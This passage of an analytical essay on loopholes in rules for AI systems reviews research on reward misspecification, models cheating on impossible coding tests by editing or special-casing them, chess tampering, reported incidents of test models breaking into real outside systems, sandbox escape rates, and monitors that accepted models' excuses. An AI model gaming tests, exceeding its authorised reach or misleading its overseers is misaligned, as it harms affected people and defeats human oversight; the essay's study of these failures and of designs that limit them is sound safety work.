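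The Andersons' principle did come from a search, but a much safer kind. GenEth judged candidate principles by whether they matched ethicists' answers, not by how many patients took their pills. The search therefore did not tend to favour principles that got patients to take pills by improper means, and gaps such as the one that would allow hiding a pill in tea were accidental.

### Small agents in traffic, a pandemic and a clinic

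Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, systematically tested how exploitation changes as an agent gets stronger, which accounts of surprising behaviour can't show. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments, using nine deliberately faulty proxy objectives. They then judged each agent by its true reward, a separate score for what the designers wanted.

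Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for lane changes. Others measured the wrong thing, such as cars' average speed instead of people's commuting time. One measured the right kind of thing in too small an area, by monitoring speeds only near a junction. The table shows what happened as the agents' neural networks got larger.

| Environment | What the agent decides | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
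|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | How fast some of the cars accelerate | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID response | Whether to raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | How a plane moves and when it shoots | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | How much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favoured short commutes, while the proxy reward favoured a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. The highway held far more cars than the ramp, so the average speed went up. The average commute also went up, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

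Pan and colleagues call this kind of abrupt change a phase transition. Agents behave acceptably up to some network size, but larger ones switch to a different strategy and the true reward drops sharply. The steady improvement among the smaller agents would have given little warning of this drop.

The experimenters also varied three other capabilities, each in one environment. When they let the traffic agents control acceleration more precisely, the proxy score stayed about the same but the true reward fell. When more infection testing gave the COVID agent better information, its true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had not lowered the true reward in that game, so a safe result for one capability did not carry over to another.

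The COVID agent had only three possible actions a day. Over a run of 200 simulated days, these make about 10⁹⁵ possible sequences, though many have the same effect. Training rewarded the agent for the results of whole runs. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The proxy left out how politically difficult it is to restrict people who can see few signs of an epidemic. A short list of actions therefore doesn't keep the option set small if the machine learns from the results of long sequences. The reminder robot has twice as many actions, but it chooses them one at a time and learns from none of them.

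The glucose environment is the closest of the four to medical care. Every five minutes, the agent saw the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and set the next dose. Its proxy measured health risk, particularly the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the expected cost to a patient with little money, including insulin and emergency visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. At the prices they used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

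Whether this counts as a failure depends on the patient. Many people would gladly pay more for a lower risk, and a doctor who set the agent's objective might consider the result a success. Still, the case shows how a reasonable measure of health can leave out something that matters to a particular patient, as the reminder robot's three duties left out privacy. It doesn't show that a medical controller will suddenly become dangerous as it gets larger, because the true reward fell without a phase transition.

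In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, better proxy scores generally went with better true rewards, even for agents that exploited the difference between the two. A designer who compared the two on ordinary behaviour would probably have approved the proxy.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically, by comparing each agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every method they tried had a detection score below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. One method scored 45% on the COVID task. This bears on premise 5 of the loophole critique, because the people in charge may not notice a loophole in time, even when the machine is simple and they have a well-behaved one for comparison.

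The results also contain some good news for machine ethics. Four of the nine faulty proxies caused no fall in true reward as networks grew, and small networks generally behaved reasonably. In the merging task, the experimenters' trusted example agent had a single hidden layer of four units. Weakness did protect against faulty objectives here, but the protection ended at a very low level of capability. Even the larger networks in the traffic tasks received only the positions and speeds of a few nearby cars.

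### From faulty scores to ethical rules

Later systems still have this problem. Dharna and colleagues conclude that foundation models, the large models trained on data from across the internet, can make these failures worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains mathematically how this can happen when developers train a model on people's ratings. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of real acceptability and a spurious feature that raters favour. Training pushes the model towards answers with a high total. In a simple two-point example, this lowers the proportion of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked like a good predictor during training. Language models can also exploit the wording of a rule, which requires an understanding that none of Pan and colleagues' agents had.

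These experiments all concern proxy objectives, though, and Pan and colleagues gave none of their agents an ethical rule. A proxy objective rewards an agent for getting more of something, so the agent gains from every flaw that raises the total. A prohibition gives a machine no reason to act, so the machine gains from a gap in it only when the prohibition blocks something the machine is pursuing. A hospital courier that is barred from patients' rooms would gain from a gap in that rule only if going through a room made a delivery faster.

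The closest things to rules in the collections are GenProg's limit on processor time and Ofria's test for faster copying. Neither was an ethical rule, but both forbade something, and in both cases a blind search produced programs that complied but defeated the purpose. Rules therefore seem vulnerable to loopholes when a search rewards what they are meant to prevent.

Ethical rules can also turn into proxy objectives. The reminder robot's duties are already numerical ratings, but it uses them only to compare six actions at a time. Suppose a manufacturer trained a successor by trial and error to earn the highest total rating over several months, with points for every dose taken and a penalty for overriding a refusal. The new robot might learn to bring the tablets late at night, when its patients were too sleepy to refuse. It could learn this without any concept of refusal, because its total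 would have been higher on the nights when it came late.

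## How understanding a rule makes it easier to exploit

A robot trained by trial and error might need months to learn to bring tablets late at night. A system that understood the rule about refusals could work out the same trick before its first shift. It would need to know that the rule applies only when a patient says no, and that sleepy patients rarely say it.

Searching more widely raises *n*, the number of options a machine compares, while understanding the rule raises *p*, the chance that a given option is a loophole. If one option in 1,000 is a loophole, ten random draws include at least one about 1% of the time. If the machine reasons about the rule's wording, and one in five of the options it thinks of is a loophole, ten such options include at least one about 89% of the time.

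"Understanding" a rule here means being able to predict what its author wanted and where the wording departs from that. This ability can help someone obey a rule as well as exploit it. Researchers have been measuring its effect in language models since 2025, partly with methods from research on children.

### Why children use loopholes

The cognitive scientist Sophie Bridgers and her colleagues study how children use loopholes, doing what an adult literally asked while ignoring what the adult meant. *Learning Loopholes* describes four studies with 733 participants in the United States. Children start using loopholes at about five or six. Those aged four to ten expected to get into less trouble for using a loophole than for openly disobeying. Those aged five to ten predicted that other children would use loopholes more when their goals conflicted with the adult's.

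A child therefore needs a motive as well as the ability to exploit a loophole. The motive is partly that people punish loopholes less than refusal. In *Loopholes*, an earlier paper on the subject, adults also rated loopholes as having milder consequences than refusing. But *Skirting the Sacred* found, in an experiment with 360 people, that people judged a loophole to be as bad as non-compliance when a moral rule was at stake. By that standard, a care robot that got round a patient's refusal while keeping to the wording of its rule would be judged as harshly as one that broke the rule outright.

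### Giving one when the user wants some

Choi and colleagues tested 14 language models on their gold rings example, in which the loophole is to hand over exactly one ring. They varied the number of objects from 10 to 10,000, and their value from that of a paper clip to that of a sports car.

Llama-3.1-70B used the loophole, handing over exactly one object, in 318 of 480 trials (66%). Gemini 2.0 Flash used it too. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, both models answered correctly every time, so they had not misread the request.

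Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all five Qwen 2.5 models also answered that question perfectly, but they tended to hand over more than one object. Models that knew what the user wanted could therefore behave either way. Within the Qwen family, though, larger models gave away less than smaller ones.

A harder test used sentences whose meaning depends on how the reader groups the words. Suppose a tax rule sets a rate of 30% for anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and 10% for everyone else. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated pays 30% if the donation is enough by itself, and 10% if the rule covers only Texans. Choi and colleagues also ran each case with the two rates swapped. A model that always grouped the words the same way would gain in one version and lose in the other, so it could gain on average only by changing its reading to suit its goal.

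Larger models generally did better, both on tax and in a card game with similar rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had interpreted "some" generously, gained more than the other two proprietary models, though it was far from exploiting every case. A model that passes up one kind of loophole may therefore use another.

The tax results are hard to interpret because many models predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less, and some reasoned that high rates reduce revenue. A model that makes this prediction has no basis for treating a low bill as defeating the rule's purpose. The card game is better evidence, since the larger models correctly predicted that an opponent would want them to score fewer points.

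The larger, more capable models exploited ambiguous rules more often, but they also followed clear rules more reliably. When only one reading was possible, GPT-4o complied more than 99% of the time, while the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so about 79% of the time.

In a third experiment, the models chose how to act in 36 stories that Bridgers and her colleagues had written for research on people. In one, someone asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the loophole is to add a single sheet. The models' choices did not consistently depend on whether the request came from a boss or a subordinate, although people's use of loopholes does. The models were also no more willing to comply when the object involved was nearly worthless, though one might expect a person to be. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that a model will use loopholes only when a person would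 expect to get away with it.

In all these experiments, the experimenters gave the models a conflicting goal. The results show that a model can find a gap by reasoning when its instructions give it a motive, but not how often it would look for gaps without a motive.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Programmers check their code with tests, which run it and compare its output with the expected result. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for 452 programming problems to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The experimenters told the models to prioritise the written instructions over the tests. A program could pass only by violating those instructions, so the pass rate measures how often the models cheated.

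Of the 452 problems, 349 came from real software projects with many files, and the rest were short, self-contained puzzles. When the experimenters had altered a single expected result, GPT-5, which was allowed at most ten attempts per problem, cheated on 76% of the realistic problems and 2.9% of the puzzles. Picking candidates at random would match the 76% rate in ten attempts only if about 13% of the candidates were successful cheats. The blind searches in the previous section often needed thousands of attempts.

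The experimenters also told the models not to modify the tests. Some modified them anyway, which is disobedience. GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests alone and wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from others, much as Ofria's digital organisms had evolved to do. This follows the instruction but defeats its purpose, so it is a loophole. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests, at least on the problems with openly contradictory tests. The overall cheating rates therefore include both loopholes and broken rules.

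Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models also cheated more on problems whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a difficult problem a model has to understand a lot of code even to cheat, which fits the idea that understanding makes exploitation easier.

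Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues had already compared stronger and weaker models in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025). They told language models to win at chess against a powerful chess program. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, often tampered with the game instead of playing it. Older models such as GPT-4o did so only after the experimenters told them that ordinary play would not work. This fits a difference in understanding, since the older models had to be told what the newer ones worked out themselves. But the experimenters asked the models only to win and did not mention playing fairly.

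### Capability or training?

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, describe the chess experiment as a single toy setting. They built eight settings of their own, five of which involve no programming. In one, a customer service assistant is supposed to send every customer a link to rate its performance, but it can raise its average rating by not sending the link to angry customers. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

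To separate the effect of training from other differences between models, the researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model exploited its instructions more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from examples written by reasoning models. On average, exploitation rose by 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used programming problems.

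Part of that increase is probably due to greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks to reach a point where they could cheat. Letting a finished model reason for longer had a much weaker effect. All six models in that comparison exploited more at the high reasoning setting than at the low, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models exploited as much or more with no written reasoning.

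The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an even larger difference between two related models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6% of the benchmark's tasks, while R1-Zero, which developers made from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9%, about 23 times as many. The survey presents this as suggestive evidence about one family of models, not as evidence of a general effect of size.

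Other results from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) support that caution. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2%, and neither exploited any, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and exploited 0.9%. If capability alone determined exploitation, the two Claude models would have exploited more tasks than GPT-4o.

Capability seems to determine which loopholes a model can find, but whether the model uses them depends largely on its training. Rewarding a model for passing imperfect tests makes it more likely to exploit the next test, and other training can reduce this tendency. Similarly, a six-year-old who can think of a loophole doesn't use it every time someone asks them to do something.

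### What newer models do

AI companies publish their own measurements in system cards, which report on the testing of new models. *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), covers impossible programming problems and tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports how often cheating earned a reward during training. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, also released in September, would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible.

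| What the test measures | Earlier model | Later model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible programming problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% | *Section 4a* |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% | *Section 4a* |
| Cheating on computer-use tasks, with an instruction not to | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 3.8% | *Section 4a* |
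| Cheating that earned a reward in programming exercises during training | Claude models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5: 0.12% to 0.44% | Claude Mythos 5.1: about 0.06% | Anthropic |
| Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% | OpenAI |

In every row, the more capable model exploits less. The programming problems differ from those Zhong and colleagues used, so these rates are not directly comparable with GPT-5's 76%. But they contradict the prediction that each stronger model will exploit its instructions more often than the last.

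A low cheating rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Claude Mythos 5.1 cheated on about 15% of a new set of computer-use tasks. Anthropic traced this behaviour to the model's training. Some exercises showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so accidentally rewarded it for guessing one. About half of the computer-use exercises either encouraged cheating or left an easy way to do it, and Anthropic removed those exercises from future training.

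Anthropic had checked those exercises beforehand with older models, which could not find certain exploits. It has since found that weaker models find more of them when given much more computing time and better instructions. Search can therefore make up for some missing understanding. A designer who tests a rule with a weak model and finds no loophole has learned only that this model did not find one in the time it had.

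Stronger models can also invent new kinds of exploit even as they exploit rules less often overall. *Reward Hacking*, another part of the online summary, describes two that were first seen in Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model was supposed to make a program run faster, but it moved the work outside the part that the test timed.

A model also needs the opportunity to exploit a loophole. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding company Cursor of a test built from real software faults that programmers had already repaired. In 63% of its successful solutions, Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the published repair instead of working one out. Its scores dropped sharply when Cursor cut off most of the routes to the answer, although the model was as intelligent as before.

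Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, a warning that applies to the 0% in the table.

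Understanding a rule also does not always restrain a model that has begun to misbehave. Researchers can look for patterns inside a model that correspond to particular ideas. Based on such methods, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal while representing them internally as transgressions. Explaining the rule more fully would not help much in such cases, because the model lacks a strong enough reason to comply.

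### What clearer instructions achieve

Clearer wording does help when the problem is ambiguity. Zhong and colleagues compared several versions of their instructions. The loosest told the model to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified. The strictest told it to stop if it found a faulty test, explain the fault, and not write code to get around it. On the puzzles with openly contradictory tests, the strictest version cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%.

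Stricter wording had a much smaller effect on the realistic problems, reducing GPT-5's cheating from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A workplace rule is more like these problems than like the puzzles, where everything relevant fits on a page, as it does for a rule in a philosophy seminar.

Giving models an acceptable way to stop worked better for some of them. When models could end a realistic task by asking for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but the models then did worse on the honest versions of the problems.

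Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit available in each setting. Invalid sales fell almost to zero, but cheating on the programming tasks fell much less. They point out that designers will seldom know every exploit in advance, so such warnings will probably work less well in practice. A warning against one loophole amends the rule, and it has the same weakness as the long lists of exceptions that Tolmeijer and colleagues described.

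### A patient who says no

None of these experiments involved a patient. Choi and colleagues avoided medicine because they thought that asking a model for "some medical care" might trigger its safety training and distort the results. A model may well take more care with a sick person than with gold rings, but these experiments can't show whether it does. The sales and customer service settings come closest to testing ethical rules, since the exploits there involve dishonesty. Models used those exploits.

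Suppose a manufacturer replaces the reminder robot's software with a language model and tells the model to get as many doses taken as possible and to respect the patient's refusal. This case has the same structure as the experiment with the rings. The rule doesn't define what counts as a refusal or how long one lasts. The model could treat "not now" as a request to be asked again in ten minutes, or wait until the patient is too drowsy to object. It could also phrase the question so that silence counts as agreement.

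The original robot could do none of this deliberately. The new system can do it just by talking, without an extra action such as hiding a pill in tea. Language makes premise 2 of the loophole critique true by giving the system more options, and understanding makes premise 4 true by letting the system find the gap in a few attempts.

Understanding would also help the same patient in other ways. Unlike the original robot, a language model could recognise that a patient's dizziness matters and call a nurse. It could also recognise that a woman who turns her head away has refused without saying so. If a manufacturer removed this ability in order to prevent loopholes, the older failures would return.

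The manufacturer would do better to first remove the incentive by not scoring the system on doses taken. The rule could then state its purpose, for example that the patient decides what goes into her body, and forbid the system from offering the medicine again until a nurse has spoken to her. Calling the nurse should count as finishing the job properly, like the option to stop that greatly reduced GPT-5's cheating.

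Even a low rate of exploitation adds up. In an invented example, a system gets round one refusal in 1,000, and a chain of care homes records 200 refusals a day. The system would then get round a refusal about once every five days, yet a company that tested it on only 100 refusals before selling it would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The staff might not notice afterwards either. Zhong and colleagues had other language models check the records of the realistic problems for cheating, and these monitors caught between 42% and 65% of it. Some of the cheating models gave plausible technical reasons for what they did, and the monitors accepted them. A log entry reading "patient reconsidered and took the tablet at 9.40 p.m." would look equally reasonable whether she had changed her mind or had been too tired to argue.

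## When a narrow task is given to a general-purpose model

The language model that got round a patient's refusal did so only by talking to her. A manufacturer would probably connect such a system to more than a loudspeaker, perhaps to the home's e-mail, the patients' records and the pharmacy's ordering page. Each connection extends the system's reach, the range of things it can act on.

The original reminder robot stayed within its narrow job because it had only six actions. A general-purpose model with the same job can take far more. If the patient's tablets ran out, the robot would keep reminding her to take them. The model could ask the pharmacy for more, which would help, or it could approve a new prescription itself with a password that a doctor had left in an e-mail. An instruction to make sure she takes her tablets doesn't rule out either action.

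### Care robots and what they can reach

Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, found no evidence of ethical reasoning in the elder-care robots then on sale, although some research prototypes addressed parts of the problem. They assumed that makers lacked an agreed standard and proposed seven scenarios for testing a robot, including the Andersons' case of a patient who ignores a reminder. They cautioned that a robot could handle all seven well and still have only a limited kind of ethical ability.

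In their examples, robots that can do more raise more ethical difficulties. Obi, which helps people eat, raises few concerns apart from safety. Pepper, which can move around and make video calls, also raises concerns about privacy and autonomy, because a caller can steer its camera into a room where somebody doesn't want to be seen. A caller could do this even if Pepper were no more intelligent than Obi.

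More capability can also solve a problem. In another scenario, a monitoring robot follows a patient to the door of a bedridden neighbour's room. It can go in and film the neighbour, or stay outside and lose sight of the patient. If it can also alert a care worker, it can protect both the patient and the neighbour.

The bathroom scenario shows how much one extra action can matter. When a patient tells the robot not to follow her in, Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that it could wait outside and enter only if she takes unusually long, for example one standard deviation longer than average. If the lengths of her visits follow a bell curve, about 16% of ordinary visits last that long. At five visits a day, the robot would walk in on her needlessly on more than half of all days. A robot that could call through the door and wait for an answer would seldom need to go in.

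The makers of care products had begun to build on general platforms by 2023. *Autonomy and Dignity for Elderly Using Socially Assistive Technologies*, by Sylvester, Temesgen and colleagues, divides the technology into social robots and virtual assistants, and describes assistants that use the conversational abilities of Amazon Alexa and Google's voice platform. The field moves fast, so this account and the 2022 finding are weak evidence about what a care home can buy in 2026. But unlike the Andersons, a company that builds on a general platform did not choose all the machine's abilities, so it has to find out what they are and switch off the ones the job doesn't need.

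### When the boundary is missing

The best-documented cases of general models going beyond a narrow task come from security testing, where the model's job is to break into a computer. These cases are a poor guide to how often a care assistant would misbehave, since nobody asks it to attack anything, but they show what can happen when a model's task is meant to be limited and the limit isn't in place.

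In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. It added a fourth in a longer alignment assessment that September. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

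The four models responded differently:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
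| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task |

The instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise or limit where the model could look. The test's designers had relied on the network to contain the model, so they wrote no rule for what it should do if it got out. Opus 4.7 treated the lack of a rule as permission. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was a fair target because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. A care assistant that found it could open another patient's records might reason the same way.

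Anthropic changed its explanation between the two reports. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was also at fault. It identified "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm.

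The evidence for biased reasoning came partly from rerunning the models from points within the incidents. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

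Opus 4.7 was easier to restrain, and went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued in most reruns.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training was not directly rewarding it. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning.

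None of this resembles Muehlhauser and Helm's machine that removes its own rules. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. That is probably right, but a safety barrier would also have prevented many accidents in which someone drove on despite its absence.

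The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those in the July review. This rate is reassuring only if the connection was open in most of the runs, and the review covered every run in which a model *could* have got online. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The two rates are not directly comparable because they cover different models and acts, but the gap suggests that working boundaries, as well as good behaviour, kept the first rate low.

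### More capable models that stay inside

In Anthropic's later tests, more capable models overstepped less, even though they can find more ways out. Anthropic put the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit the files, tools and networks a program can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often three models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

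| Model | Released | Scenarios in which it used something from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 3.1% |

Lack of skill can't explain the drop. Mythos 5.2, which found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in a test, was no more inclined to use this weakness than Opus 5.5, which found 81.3%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) likewise describes a model that matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most work but is much less likely than other recent models to act outside its boundaries or do things that are hard to reverse.

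The replication of the Mythos 5 incident supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

A model can also reach outside its sandbox without doing much there. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where something outside would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. For a care assistant, reaching outside may itself be harmful. If it opens a neighbour's medical records to see how her doctor worded a prescription, it has invaded her privacy even if it does nothing else. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a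 sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, and Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, though a hospital might rate it higher.

These results also depend on what the models believed about their situation. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that investigators found signs in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's main behavioural audit that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

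Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. A model that correctly identifies a sandbox as a test might therefore be more likely to take harmful actions there than in a real hospital. It might also mistake a real hospital for a test.

A tendency to stay within boundaries also doesn't make a model refuse bad requests. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. A care assistant could keep strictly to its own task and still tell a prying visitor what medication the woman in the next bed takes.

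### Permitted actions and prohibited actions

A designer can limit what a general-purpose model can do by listing either prohibited or permitted actions. A list of prohibitions allows any action the designer forgot to rule out, as with Russell's coffee robot. A list of permitted actions avoids this problem, but it also blocks helpful actions the designer forgot to include.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant connected to a hospital's computers has 10,000 possible actions, 100 of them harmful. A careful designer prohibits 95 of the harmful actions and misses five. The assistant is then almost fully useful, but a capable model may find the five that were missed. If the designer instead permits only eight actions and checks each one, the assistant cannot take any of the 100 harmful actions, but it also loses 9,892 harmless ones.

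The difference grows when the system changes. If the hospital installs software that adds 1,000 actions, the prohibitions allow all of them until someone updates the list, while the permitted list blocks them all. If someone forgets to update the permitted list, users will complain that the assistant can't do something, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until the assistant has done some damage.

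Where the list is kept also matters. A designer can write it into the model's instructions or have separate software check each action before it happens. Written instructions can help. O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures reduced how often models reached outside their sandboxes by up to 96%. Their measures included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report a weakness. A reduction of that size would bring a rate of one in three down to about one in 75. But an instruction works only if the model follows it, and a task can override a model's caution, as it did in the four models that attacked real systems.

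Separate software doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether several automatic checks would have caught the three main ones.

| Check | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| Monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Filters that block cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode, which examines an agent's actions before they run | Would have blocked two |
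| Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Caught two and missed Mythos 5 |

These results probably overstate how well the checks work, because known incidents are easier to catch. The failure in the last row is the most informative. The monitor missed Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The monitors in Zhong and colleagues' programming tests similarly accepted plausible excuses.

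If software only checks actions against a list of permitted ones, it will block a model from publishing a package when "publish a package" isn't on the list, whatever the model's reasons. But this kind of check can't recognise a harmful use of a permitted action, because that requires some judgement about purpose. A designer could use a list to limit what the model can do and a monitor to check how it uses the permitted actions.

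Companies already apply the same idea to people who might misuse a model. Anthropic explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the riskiest arrangement is to give users direct access to the model. The risk is much lower if users can receive only particular outputs, such as a security alert or a repair for a software flaw. This restriction leaves the model's capabilities unchanged but limits what a malicious customer can get from it.

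### What limits cost

Filters for prohibited requests can lower a model's performance on other tasks, and the loss can be measured because Anthropic sells the same model with and without some of the filters. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, was also a single model. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands, according to a software developer's post (paddo, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, 2026). The filters caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

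Filters can block fewer harmless requests as they become more accurate. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, while Anthropic described the protection as equally robust. A permitted list, however, blocks harmless actions by design, so blocking fewer of them requires a longer list, not better software.

Designers also have to decide what happens after a block. When Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on that fallback model. An assistant in a care home might have no fallback. If a filter stops it from discussing an overdose, a patient who has just swallowed too many tablets may get no reply.

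### A medication assistant with four actions

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a language model's understanding but limit what the model can do. It connects the model to software that accepts only four actions: play a reminder, record a dose, record a refusal and call the nurse. The reminder must be one of twenty sentences that a nurse has approved.

Much of the restriction comes from the fixed sentences. If the permitted action were "speak to the patient", the list would still have four entries, but a 30-word message with 1,000 possible words in each position can take 10⁹⁰ forms. Most would be nonsense, but the rest would include messages that could frighten or flatter someone into taking a tablet. With twenty approved sentences and the three other actions, the system has 23 options. The model can still understand whatever the patient says, so it can recognise that dizziness is a reason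 to call the nurse.

Premise 2 of the loophole critique no longer holds for any loophole that needs an action outside those 23. The assistant can't hide a pill in tea, order a stronger drug or read the neighbour's records. The list therefore restores only the part of the weak-agent assumption that concerns acting on the world. The model is still as good at comparing options, planning and understanding people, and it can apply those skills to the actions it has left.

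Even if reminders are a permitted action, the assistant could play one at a bad time, such as late at night, when a drowsy patient won't refuse. So the software also has to limit when the assistant can use each action. It might allow reminders only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., at most three for each dose, and none after a refusal until a nurse has visited. The designer can then work out the worst that the assistant could do with its permitted actions, even though nobody could list all the conversations it might have. Each action has to be tolerable at the worst moment the software allows, whereas the Andersons needed their robot's actions to be acceptable when its principle ranked them first.

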